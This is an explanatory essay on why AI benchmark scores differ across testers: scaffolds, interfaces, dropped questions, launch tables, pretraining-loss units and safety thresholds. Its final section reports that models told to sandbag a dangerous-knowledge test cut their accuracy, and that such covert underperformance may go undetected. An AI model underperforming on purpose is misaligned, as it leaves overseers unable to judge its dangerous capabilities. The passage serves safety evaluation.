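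A limit on time or steps penalises models that work slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a test of building working attacks from 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's code. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol scored low because of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and it reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Using that higher score, which the main table omits, reduces Astra's lead from 33.5 points to 27.5 and makes its score about 3.4 times Sol's instead of about seven times.

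### Interfaces and hosts

Testers reach most models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Many companies offer their own interface and a second one compatible with OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which lets testers run many companies' models with the same code. Using the compatible interface can lower a model's score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-percentage-point difference between the two interfaces on tau-bench, according to Epoch AI. The test has the model act as a customer-service agent while a second model plays the customer. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API.

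Independent testers are more likely than developers to use the common format. Epoch AI says its tests use Chat Completions for OpenAI's models, which could make its results for them slightly lower than OpenAI's. The size of MiniMax's figure suggests that the common format left out something the model needed, and the ARC-AGI-3 results below show one way this can happen.

The choice of host also matters for models with downloadable weights. Epoch AI found differences between hosts for every open model it tested, and considers the host the most important factor in how testers access a model. Possible causes include different serving software, outdated chat templates and bugs. How a host divides a model among its chips has a small but measurable effect. The cut-off replies and failed requests that lowered some hosts' GPQA-Diamond scores are likely to have a larger effect in agent tests, where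 one lost reply can cause a task with dozens of steps to fail. On tau-bench, a faulty host can also affect the simulated customer. Epoch AI used GLM-4.6 as both agent and customer when it compared hosts on that test.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the loss of earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple puzzle games with no instructions. The agent has to discover the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, gives every model the same deliberately plain scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with that scaffold.

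OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of that low score to two features of the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record instead of cutting it. On the public games, Sol then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

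Whether this is a fair way to run the test depends on what the changes were for. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out scaffolds built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that standard. OpenAI's own products also use them, so the higher score is the better guide to what customers get.

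When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a table with scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own scaffold with two changed settings. The Next Web (2026) repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% as a comparison between Astra and its predecessor.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score under both conditions on a set of unpublished games. Sol has no matching result with the two settings, but in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*, Ted Sanders of OpenAI estimated that Sol would score roughly 30% with them and agreed that the comparison in the launch table was not like for like.

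| Model | Standard scaffold | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
| Gap | 54.9 points | About 70 points |

The launch table's 92.1-point gap is the difference between Astra's score in the right-hand column and Sol's in the left. Between 22 and 37 of those points came from the scaffold, depending on which column is used to compare both models. Most of the gap was real, and Astra's improvement over Sol was very large in either column.

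The scaffold also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. With the standard scaffold, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six effort settings. With the scaffold that used retained reasoning and compaction, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. A tester who used only the second scaffold would conclude that effort hardly matters on this test.

An earlier gap between Opus 5 and Sol is harder to interpret. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times Sol's score. Sanders's estimate for Sol would erase that lead, but it would also compare Sol in a scaffold suited to it with Opus 5 in the plain one. Sol's 38.3% is even less comparable with Opus 5's score because it comes from the public games, which are easier. A fair comparison would require running Opus 5 with Anthropic's equivalent settings.

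### Different questions under one name

Two testers can match every setting and still give their models different questions. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because it could not get the other 23 to work on its systems.

Suppose a model solves 330 of the 477, which is 69.2%. If it would have failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full set would be 330/500, or 66.0%. If it would have solved them all, the score would be 353/500, or 70.6%. The true figure lies somewhere in that range of 4.6 points. More generally,

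full score − reported score = share left out × (score on omitted questions − score on kept questions)

If the model would have solved 40% of the missing problems, the full score is 4.6% × 29.2, or 1.3 points, below the reported one. By the same formula, a large omission can distort the score less than a small one. Anthropic ran BenchCAD on only 1,000 of the benchmark's 17,900 files, but it chose them at random and has found that such a sample gives nearly the same score as the full set. Problems that fail to run on a company's machines are not a random sample, and may well be harder or easier than average.

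Text-only subsets are not random samples of the full test either. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, some of which include images, and developers of text-only models have to leave those out. If one question in seven needed an image and models scored 14 points lower on those questions than on the rest, the text-only score would be two points higher than the full score.

Testers sometimes leave out faulty tasks. ProgramBench has 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. On 34 of them, the original program failed more than a tenth of its own tests, so Anthropic dropped those tasks and reported 87.6% for Fable 5.1 on the remaining 166. Anthropic also removed the six-hour time limit. Dropping the faulty tasks was sensible, but the result can't be compared with a score on all 200 tasks under the time limit.

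Benchmark makers may also correct a test and keep its name. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and in 40% of those in Tier 4, and has since produced a second version. For its index of overall ability, Epoch AI rescales the old scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%:

corrected score = old score / (1 − error rate)

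A score of 40% on the old Tiers 1–3 becomes 40/0.57, or 70%. Without the correction, a model with that score would appear to improve by 30 points just because it was tested on the new version. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the second version of Tier 4 would have been impossible on the first, where the highest possible score was about 60%.

The formula works only if no model gets credit for a faulty problem, which is not true of every benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. The best models had reached 80.3% by then. Only roughly 70% of the tasks are sound, so these models must have passed some of the broken ones. Dividing 80.3% by 0.7 would give an impossible score of 115%. The only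 way to correct such a score is to recalculate it without the broken tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after finding that problems from SWE-bench Verified were increasingly leaking into training data. It has now withdrawn the recommendation. A developer that follows such advice changes tests twice, and its scores from before and after each change are not comparable, even though all the tests have "SWE-bench" in their names.

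### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI then measured its score at about 10%. The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since the standard errors are roughly 3 points for the first score and 2 for the second. The questions, the amount of computation and the model had all changed between the tests.

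OpenAI tested o3 on a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later version with 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later version kept all 180 problems and o3 solved none of the 110 new ones, it would score 45/290, or 15.5%. Even then, the new problems would account for less than two-thirds of the drop in o3's score. If they were about as hard as the old ones, they would account for almost none of it.

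The amount of computation probably mattered more. OpenAI said in December that o3 had needed aggressive use of computation to pass 25%, and its chart included a lower figure close to the one that Epoch AI later measured. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's announcement that the December model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Extra computation would not necessarily raise a mathematics score by the same amount.

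The model had also changed. ARC Prize reported that the o3 released in April was not the model it had tested in December, and OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. Any loss of mathematical ability from that tuning is a real difference between two models with the same name. To separate that loss from the effect of computation, someone would have to run the December model on the later questions with an ordinary budget.

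OpenAI's figure was a poor guide to the product, though the two scores do not show that it was false. Customers who expected a model that scored 25% got one that scored 10% under Epoch AI's conditions. The comparison with rivals was also less fair, because the other models' scores of 2% or less did not come from the same heavy use of computation. On Epoch AI's figure, o3 still scored about five times the previous best, so its lead was real but much smaller than the announcement suggested.

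### The launch tables of September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models with tables comparing them to their rivals. Marie complained that the tables looked like controlled experiments but were collections of scores from different sources. Anthropic states in its system card that it generally takes competitors' figures from their developers or from public leaderboards, and Marie found that Google and Meta gave similar explanations.

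Marie does not object to reusing published scores. But doing so can bias a comparison if a developer tests its new model with the latest scaffold and the highest effort setting, then uses older or less carefully obtained results for its competitors. Some rules reduce that bias. For an earlier Muse Spark model, Meta promised in its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* to use either a rival's own figure or the result of Meta's attempt to reproduce it, whichever was more favourable to the rival. For coding and agent tests, however, Meta relied mainly on the rivals' own figures.

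DeepSWE, a test of 113 long programming tasks, is Marie's main example. The launch figures were 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. Meta's comparison looks fairer than the complaint suggests. According to Tenten, a technology site, Meta ran its model in mini-swe-agent, the scaffold that the public leaderboard uses for every model, and took its rivals' scores from that leaderboard.

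Muse Spark's lead is still weak evidence of greater capability. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74% on the leaderboard, which put Muse Spark ahead by 1.4 points, or less than two tasks. With 113 tasks, a score near 75% can have a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of tasks alone. Fable 5.1's larger deficit may be partly due to how the tasks were scored. Anthropic reviewed the model's failed attempts and found that it had sometimes done more than the task required, such as adding input checks, and then failed hidden tests written for one particular solution.

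Three companies published three different scores for the same rival, Opus 5, on OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents on long tasks in a desktop environment. All three scores included partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Source of the table | Opus 5 | Company's new model | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 77.9% (Fable 5.1) | August 2026 tasks, with later corrections to tasks and grading |
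| OpenAI | 70.2% | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | August 2026 tasks that work without internet access |
| Meta | 68.3% | 66.9% (Muse Spark 1.3) | None given beside the table |

Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points in OpenAI's table but would trail it by 2.8 with Anthropic's figure for Opus 5. OpenAI avoids that error by taking Opus 5's score from a run on the same offline tasks, and states in a footnote that it did not use Anthropic's modified version. Muse Spark's score, from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, is 1.4 points behind Opus 5 in Meta's table but 8.5 points behind Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.

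The largest discrepancy is on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Muse Spark's 49.6% looks better than Astra's 41.4% and Fable 5.1's 31.4%. But Meta lists Opus 5 at 50.3%, while Anthropic and OpenAI both list it at 26.9%, so Meta's figures are on a different scale. Compared with Opus 5, which appears in all three tables, Muse Spark is 0.7 points behind in Meta's, Fable 5.1 is 4.5 points ahead in Anthropic's, and Astra is 14.5 points ahead in OpenAI's. By this measure, Muse Spark drops from first place to last among the three new models, although the exact gaps may not carry over from one version of the test to another.

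Other mismatches appear only when readers compare one company's footnotes with another's. FrontierCode fails solutions that change files outside the scope of the task. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 lost points at high effort by making small, unrequested changes. Telling the model to be brief reduced the problem, but Anthropic published the score from runs without that instruction. OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and "unrelated cleanup". OpenAI says that the message resembles one in its coding product Codex and that it did not optimise the wording for the test. Even so, the message could explain Astra's small leads over Fable 5.1, which are 0.9 points on the larger version of the test and 2.4 on the smaller.

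Safeguards can also change a score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter controls on biology and cybersecurity requests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Astra scored 57.9%, ahead of Fable but behind Mythos. Each of Anthropic's scores has a standard error of up to two points, so neither of Astra's gaps is conclusive.

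When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request, an older Claude model can take over, and testers have to decide whether a task completed this way counts as a success. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 if it does and 79.03% if it doesn't. Older models helped on 23 of the 267 tasks, and the two scores imply that 16 of those ended in success. The higher score describes what a Fable 5.1 customer would experience. The lower score probably understates what the model could do without its safeguards, because it counts all 23 tasks as failures.

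## Pretraining loss as a yardstick between companies

To measure pretraining loss, a tester gives the model a text it has never seen and records how much probability the model assigned to each token that came next. This requires no scaffold, budget or grader, each of which an agent test needs and can change its score. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed pretraining loss as a measure for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards. The measure avoids most of the causes of spurious gaps in ordinary benchmarks, but its unit can change from one model to the next, which can also create spurious gaps.

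### From nats per token to bits per byte

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training and produces the base model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, a probability of 1% gives 4.6, and certainty gives 0. These values are in units called nats. The loss is their average over all T tokens in the text:

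loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

A lower pretraining loss is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, which is a perplexity of about 2.5, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

But T depends on the model, because different models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat a common phrase in program code as a single token while another cuts it into three. Suppose three models read the same 1,000 bytes of text (a byte is roughly one character of English or code).

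| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the whole text | 250 nats | 250 nats | 230 nats |
| Number of tokens | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 3.49 | 3.16 |
| Bits per byte | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Models A and B predict the text equally well. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a total loss of 250 nats means each model gave this text a probability of e⁻²⁵⁰. B's loss per token is higher only because B splits the text into fewer tokens. Model C is the best predictor of the three, yet its loss per token is 0.15 higher than A's. A model that processed the text one byte at a time and also had a total loss of 250 nats would have a loss of 0.25 per byte.

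Dividing by bytes removes the false gap, because every model reads the same number of them. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693, nats, so

bits per byte = total nats / (0.693 × number of bytes)

For A and B this is 250/693, or 0.36, so a compression program using either model's predictions could store the 1,000 bytes in about 361 bits, or 45 bytes. Pachocki relies on this equivalence between predicting and compressing when he describes pretraining as training a compressor.

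Published losses can be so close that small differences between tokenizers matter. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is 3% higher than the 0.876 of GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. If two companies' models had those losses per token, a 3% difference in the number of tokens they used for the text could explain the whole gap. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, raises the tokenizer as an objection to any limit based on perplexity. This is a good objection to limits in nats per token but a weak one to limits in bits per byte.

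### What bits per byte leaves open

Loss per byte still depends on how predictable the text is. Program code is full of repeated names and fixed phrases, so a model usually needs fewer bits per byte for code than for a novel. Collections of code also differ in predictability. If each company measures loss on its own code, and one company's programmers write long, regular boilerplate while another's write dense numerical routines, the first company's models will have lower losses even if the models are identical.

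Formatting also affects the measured loss. A tester may keep or remove comments, indentation and licence notices. When the same notice appears at the top of every file, the words after the first few add almost nothing to the total loss. Removing a thousand such notices would raise the average loss without making the rest of the code any harder to predict.

Context length is how much earlier text the model can see when it makes a prediction. Testers often cut a long text into windows, and the first tokens in each window are hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them. Suppose the first 100 tokens of a window cost 3 nats each and the rest cost 0.9. With windows of 1,000 tokens, the loss is

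(100 × 3 + 900 × 0.9) / 1,000 = 1.11

and with windows of 10,000 tokens it is 0.92. The model, text and tokenizer are the same in both cases. Testers can reduce the effect by overlapping the windows and scoring only the tokens that have plenty of text before them, but then the amount of overlap becomes another setting to report.

Batzner and colleagues, whose reruns of HELM benchmarks uncovered the reordered Entity-Matching questions, also present perplexity as a case study of a result that depends on the implementation. Perplexity needs no answer key, but the program that computes it must still split up the text, include or omit a start marker before it, and average over either tokens or documents. Averaging over documents gives a short file as much weight as a long one. Two programs that differ on these points can report different perplexities for the same model on the same text, even if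 neither has a bug.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published the losses of its base models on November 22, 2026. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026) for the AI evaluation organisation METR, the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase, which OpenAI kept out of the training data. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this.

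The figures were meant to support "common limits" on development. Under the proposal, as summarised in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), each company could adopt limits based on loss and other measurements. It would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Unlike thresholds on dangerous abilities, which are based on what a model can do, these limits would restrict how good a predictor the company may build in the meantime.

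One advantage of loss is that, unlike GPQA-Diamond scores, it does not hit a ceiling. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. A company that halves the computation needed to reach a given loss could train a better model under a computing limit, but not under a loss limit.

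The unit becomes crucial when a limit applies to more than one company. Suppose the developers of models A and B both promise to stop at a loss of 0.75 nats per token. A's developer must stop when the total loss for the 1,000-byte text falls to 188 nats. B's developer may continue until it falls to 150, because B's longer tokens keep its loss per token higher. In bits per byte, A would stop at 0.27 and B at 0.22. The same limit would let B's developer reach a much lower loss on the same text, and would give companies an incentive to adopt tokenizers with longer tokens.

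### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that the curve runs from the first Claude model to the company's latest internal ones. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so the heights of the two curves can't be compared. An Anthropic model with a loss of 0.80 could be a better or worse predictor than an OpenAI model with the same loss.

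oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply, adds that only the slopes can be compared. Even that needs some care. If models A and B both improve until they need 10% fewer nats for the same text, A's loss falls by 0.100 and B's by 0.125, so B appears to be improving faster. Percentage changes avoid this problem when the text is the same. When the texts differ, they don't fully solve it, because some texts contain more unpredictable material that no model can learn to predict. The safest comparison is within one curve, such as whether a company's loss is falling faster this year than last year.

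Anthropic mainly objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. oaoage lists the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

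GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. The finished models do differ in capability, so a reader who took equal loss to mean equal capability would miss a real gap, which is the reverse of the usual mistake.

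The equal losses are less surprising given that testers measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning. Two products trained from the same base model have the same loss by definition. The table therefore shows that loss is a weak guide to how capable a finished model can become, not that it is a bad measure of base models. Kaplan makes a similar distinction, calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

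Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on loss would miss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's tokenizer-independent log-perplexity, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from that measurement and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models as a group (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

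If the same holds at the leading companies, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does. A company that could no longer improve its base models would probably put more money and people into reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss might then speed up. According to oaoage, one of Anthropic's worries about a cap is that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make development more dangerous. Halving the speed of progress would still be a considerable slowdown, so the estimate supports adding other limits more than it supports dropping the cap.

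Anthropic also objects that companies could game the measure, because choices about training and test format can change the result. Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, a developer facing a cap on loss gains by making its base model look weak. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could be highly capable in other ways. More subtly, a company might keep code like the test text out of pretraining and teach it in the second stage, where the measurement no longer applies. Measuring loss in bits per byte would not prevent either tactic.

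### How real is the sevenfold acceleration?

OpenAI's curve attracted attention mainly because of its shape. Cotra and Denain fitted it with two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Both lines come from one company's measurements on one dataset, so differences between companies can't explain the break, but a change in how OpenAI measured its models could.

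Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token for an equally good model. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse relative to GPT-4 than it should, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was.

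A rate of 0.022 a year for a little over three years gives a total fall of about 0.07. If o200k used 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, it would have hidden a further improvement of nearly 0.03. The earlier rate would then be about 0.03 a year, and the acceleration would be about fivefold instead of sevenfold. To remove the acceleration, the new tokenizer would have had to use about a third fewer tokens, far more than one would expect for program code. The timing doesn't fit either, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost two years before the break.

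A second tokenizer change, in 2026, could distort the comparison more than the 2024 change. At 0.156 a year, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months. A tokenizer that split the same code into roughly 15% more tokens would produce a fall of that size without any improvement in the model. The concern Mowshowitz reports is about the 2024 change, but reporting bits per byte for all 13 models would rule out both distortions.

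The philosopher Toby Ord worried more generally that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. The small sample matters less for comparing models, because they are all tested on the same text and much of the error cancels.

A change that helps newer models on this text in particular does not cancel out. Suppose a tenth of the tokens come from files that use one programming library, and recent models learned that library from other sources. If their loss on those files fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the average would fall by 0.06, half of the drop since February. In a large and varied dataset, one library would hardly matter. Ivanov responds to a related criticism from Ord, that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may overstate their general improvement. Ivanov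 measured the open models on nine datasets grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous material, and the choice of group barely changed the result. But perplexities on single datasets did not always agree as closely, and OpenAI used a single source.

Part of the uncertainty comes from dividing by a small number. If the earlier rate were 0.016 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be almost ten; if it were 0.039, the ratio would be four. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. "Seven times faster" is more precise than the data allow, but even about four times faster is a large change.

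Anthropic's results are the best evidence that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is not just an artefact. METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's post and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster that year, though less clearly. Anthropic used different data, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's test files would not explain Anthropic's results. METR suggests that the two companies' trends differ partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

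That fits an explanation by a forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, who accepts the measurements but disputes what they mean. gw argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, then combined several improvements in a model known as Spud in about March 2026, so the curve shows a company catching up after a delay. The fall averages about 0.05 a year over the whole period, and the recent rate is about three times that. gw treats this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. It plausibly explains the flat years, but a catch-up should eventually end, so loss measurements from 2027 would help to test it.

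In a December 5 note, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich addressed why two indexes that combine many benchmark results, Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no matching break in 2026. If base models suddenly began improving several times faster, one might expect the finished models to do so too. According to Techkoll, they propose that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long stretch of reasoning before an answer. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in that skill can raise scores while loss stays almost the same.

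As this hypothesis predicts for the earlier period, o3 scored 22 AECI points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. But for the indexes to stay on a steady course through 2026, gains from longer reasoning must have slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining accelerated. That would be a possible but convenient coincidence, and a measurement artefact in the loss data would also explain why the indexes show no break. One could test the hypothesis by giving old and new models the same small allowance of output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, the resulting scores should show a break. They describe their explanation as possible, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

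### A measurement that two companies could share

To compare the heights of their curves, two companies would have to run their base models on the same text. Neither company's private code would work, because the other could not see it and would have good reason to distrust it. The text would have to come from elsewhere and be newer than the training data of every model compared. Ivanov met both conditions for open models by collecting web pages, code and other material from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs. The shared text should also be large and varied enough that no single library or website can change the average much.

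Companies should report the loss in bits per byte, with the formatting, context length and treatment of document openings fixed in advance. Publishing the total nats and number of bytes for each document would let readers check the conversion and calculate error bars. When a company changes its tokenizer, it should rerun its older models on the same text, each with the tokenizer it was trained with, so that the per-byte results form one continuous series.

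Someone other than the two companies should choose the text and run the measurement. An outside party can keep the text secret until the test, which makes it harder for a company to train for a low loss or, under a cap, to arrange for a high one. It can also run the same model, one with downloadable weights, on each company's system. Any difference in that model's bits per byte between the two systems would be due to a fault in the software.

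Access is the main obstacle. Ivanov could download the open models, but the leading companies usually sell only finished models and often withhold token probabilities. The outside party would have to work on the companies' own machines or rely on a program there that reads the secret text and returns one total per document. It would also need some assurance that the company built its product from the base model being tested. If those conditions were met, a gap in bits per byte would be a real difference in how well two base models predict that text. Ranking models by loss would still put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, so Anthropic wants to combine loss with measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

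## What mismatched measures do to safety tests

Limits on pretraining loss are still a proposal, but AI developers already restrict some models because of how they score on safety tests. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. The main thresholds concern attacks on computer systems, biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research. The developer tests a model in each area before release and, if it reaches a threshold, adds safeguards such as filters on requests, limits on who gets access, and tighter security for the model's weights.

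OpenAI's framework places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its coming model Astra. At the time, it planned to open the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, concludes that Astra has reached the Critical level.

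No benchmark measures either condition directly, so developers rely on test scores and expert judgement. For some tests, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", often the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile. If a choice of test protocol moves a model's score across that threshold, it changes the evidence for or against safeguards.

### Why the two errors are not equal

A developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs if a test understates a dangerous ability, or may delay a harmless product or block legitimate work if the test overstates it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post by a software blogger, attributes the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), a report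 from an industry body, adds that many cyber abilities also help defenders, so companies have to weigh that benefit.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability q that its model has the dangerous ability. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost M, and adding needless safeguards would cost N. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

q × M > (1 − q) × N, or q > N / (M + N)

If M is 19 times N, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability exceeds 5%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but the formula shows why a test that merely fails to find an ability may not justify removing safeguards. The developer needs strong evidence that the ability is absent.

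Several policies already take a similar approach. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, before concluding that the model met it. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added a set of "tracked" levels. Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

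Many protocol faults, such as truncated replies, unsuitable scaffolds and answers that the grader cannot read, make a model look less able than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound. A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Other faults make scores too high. OpenAI suspects that Astra's familiarity with old software flaws inflated one of its cyber scores.

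### A 5% task and a 50% line

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards if its model scores at least 50% on a dangerous task, but doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@k score (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) is 1 − 0.95^k.

| Attempts allowed | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 12 | 46% |
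| 14 | 51% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

If two developers have the same model and have made the same promise, the one that uses pass@12 can release the model without the safeguards, while the one that uses pass@30 must add them.

A small number of attempts can also miss the ability altogether. There is a 60% chance that ten attempts at this task would all fail, and if they did, the success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

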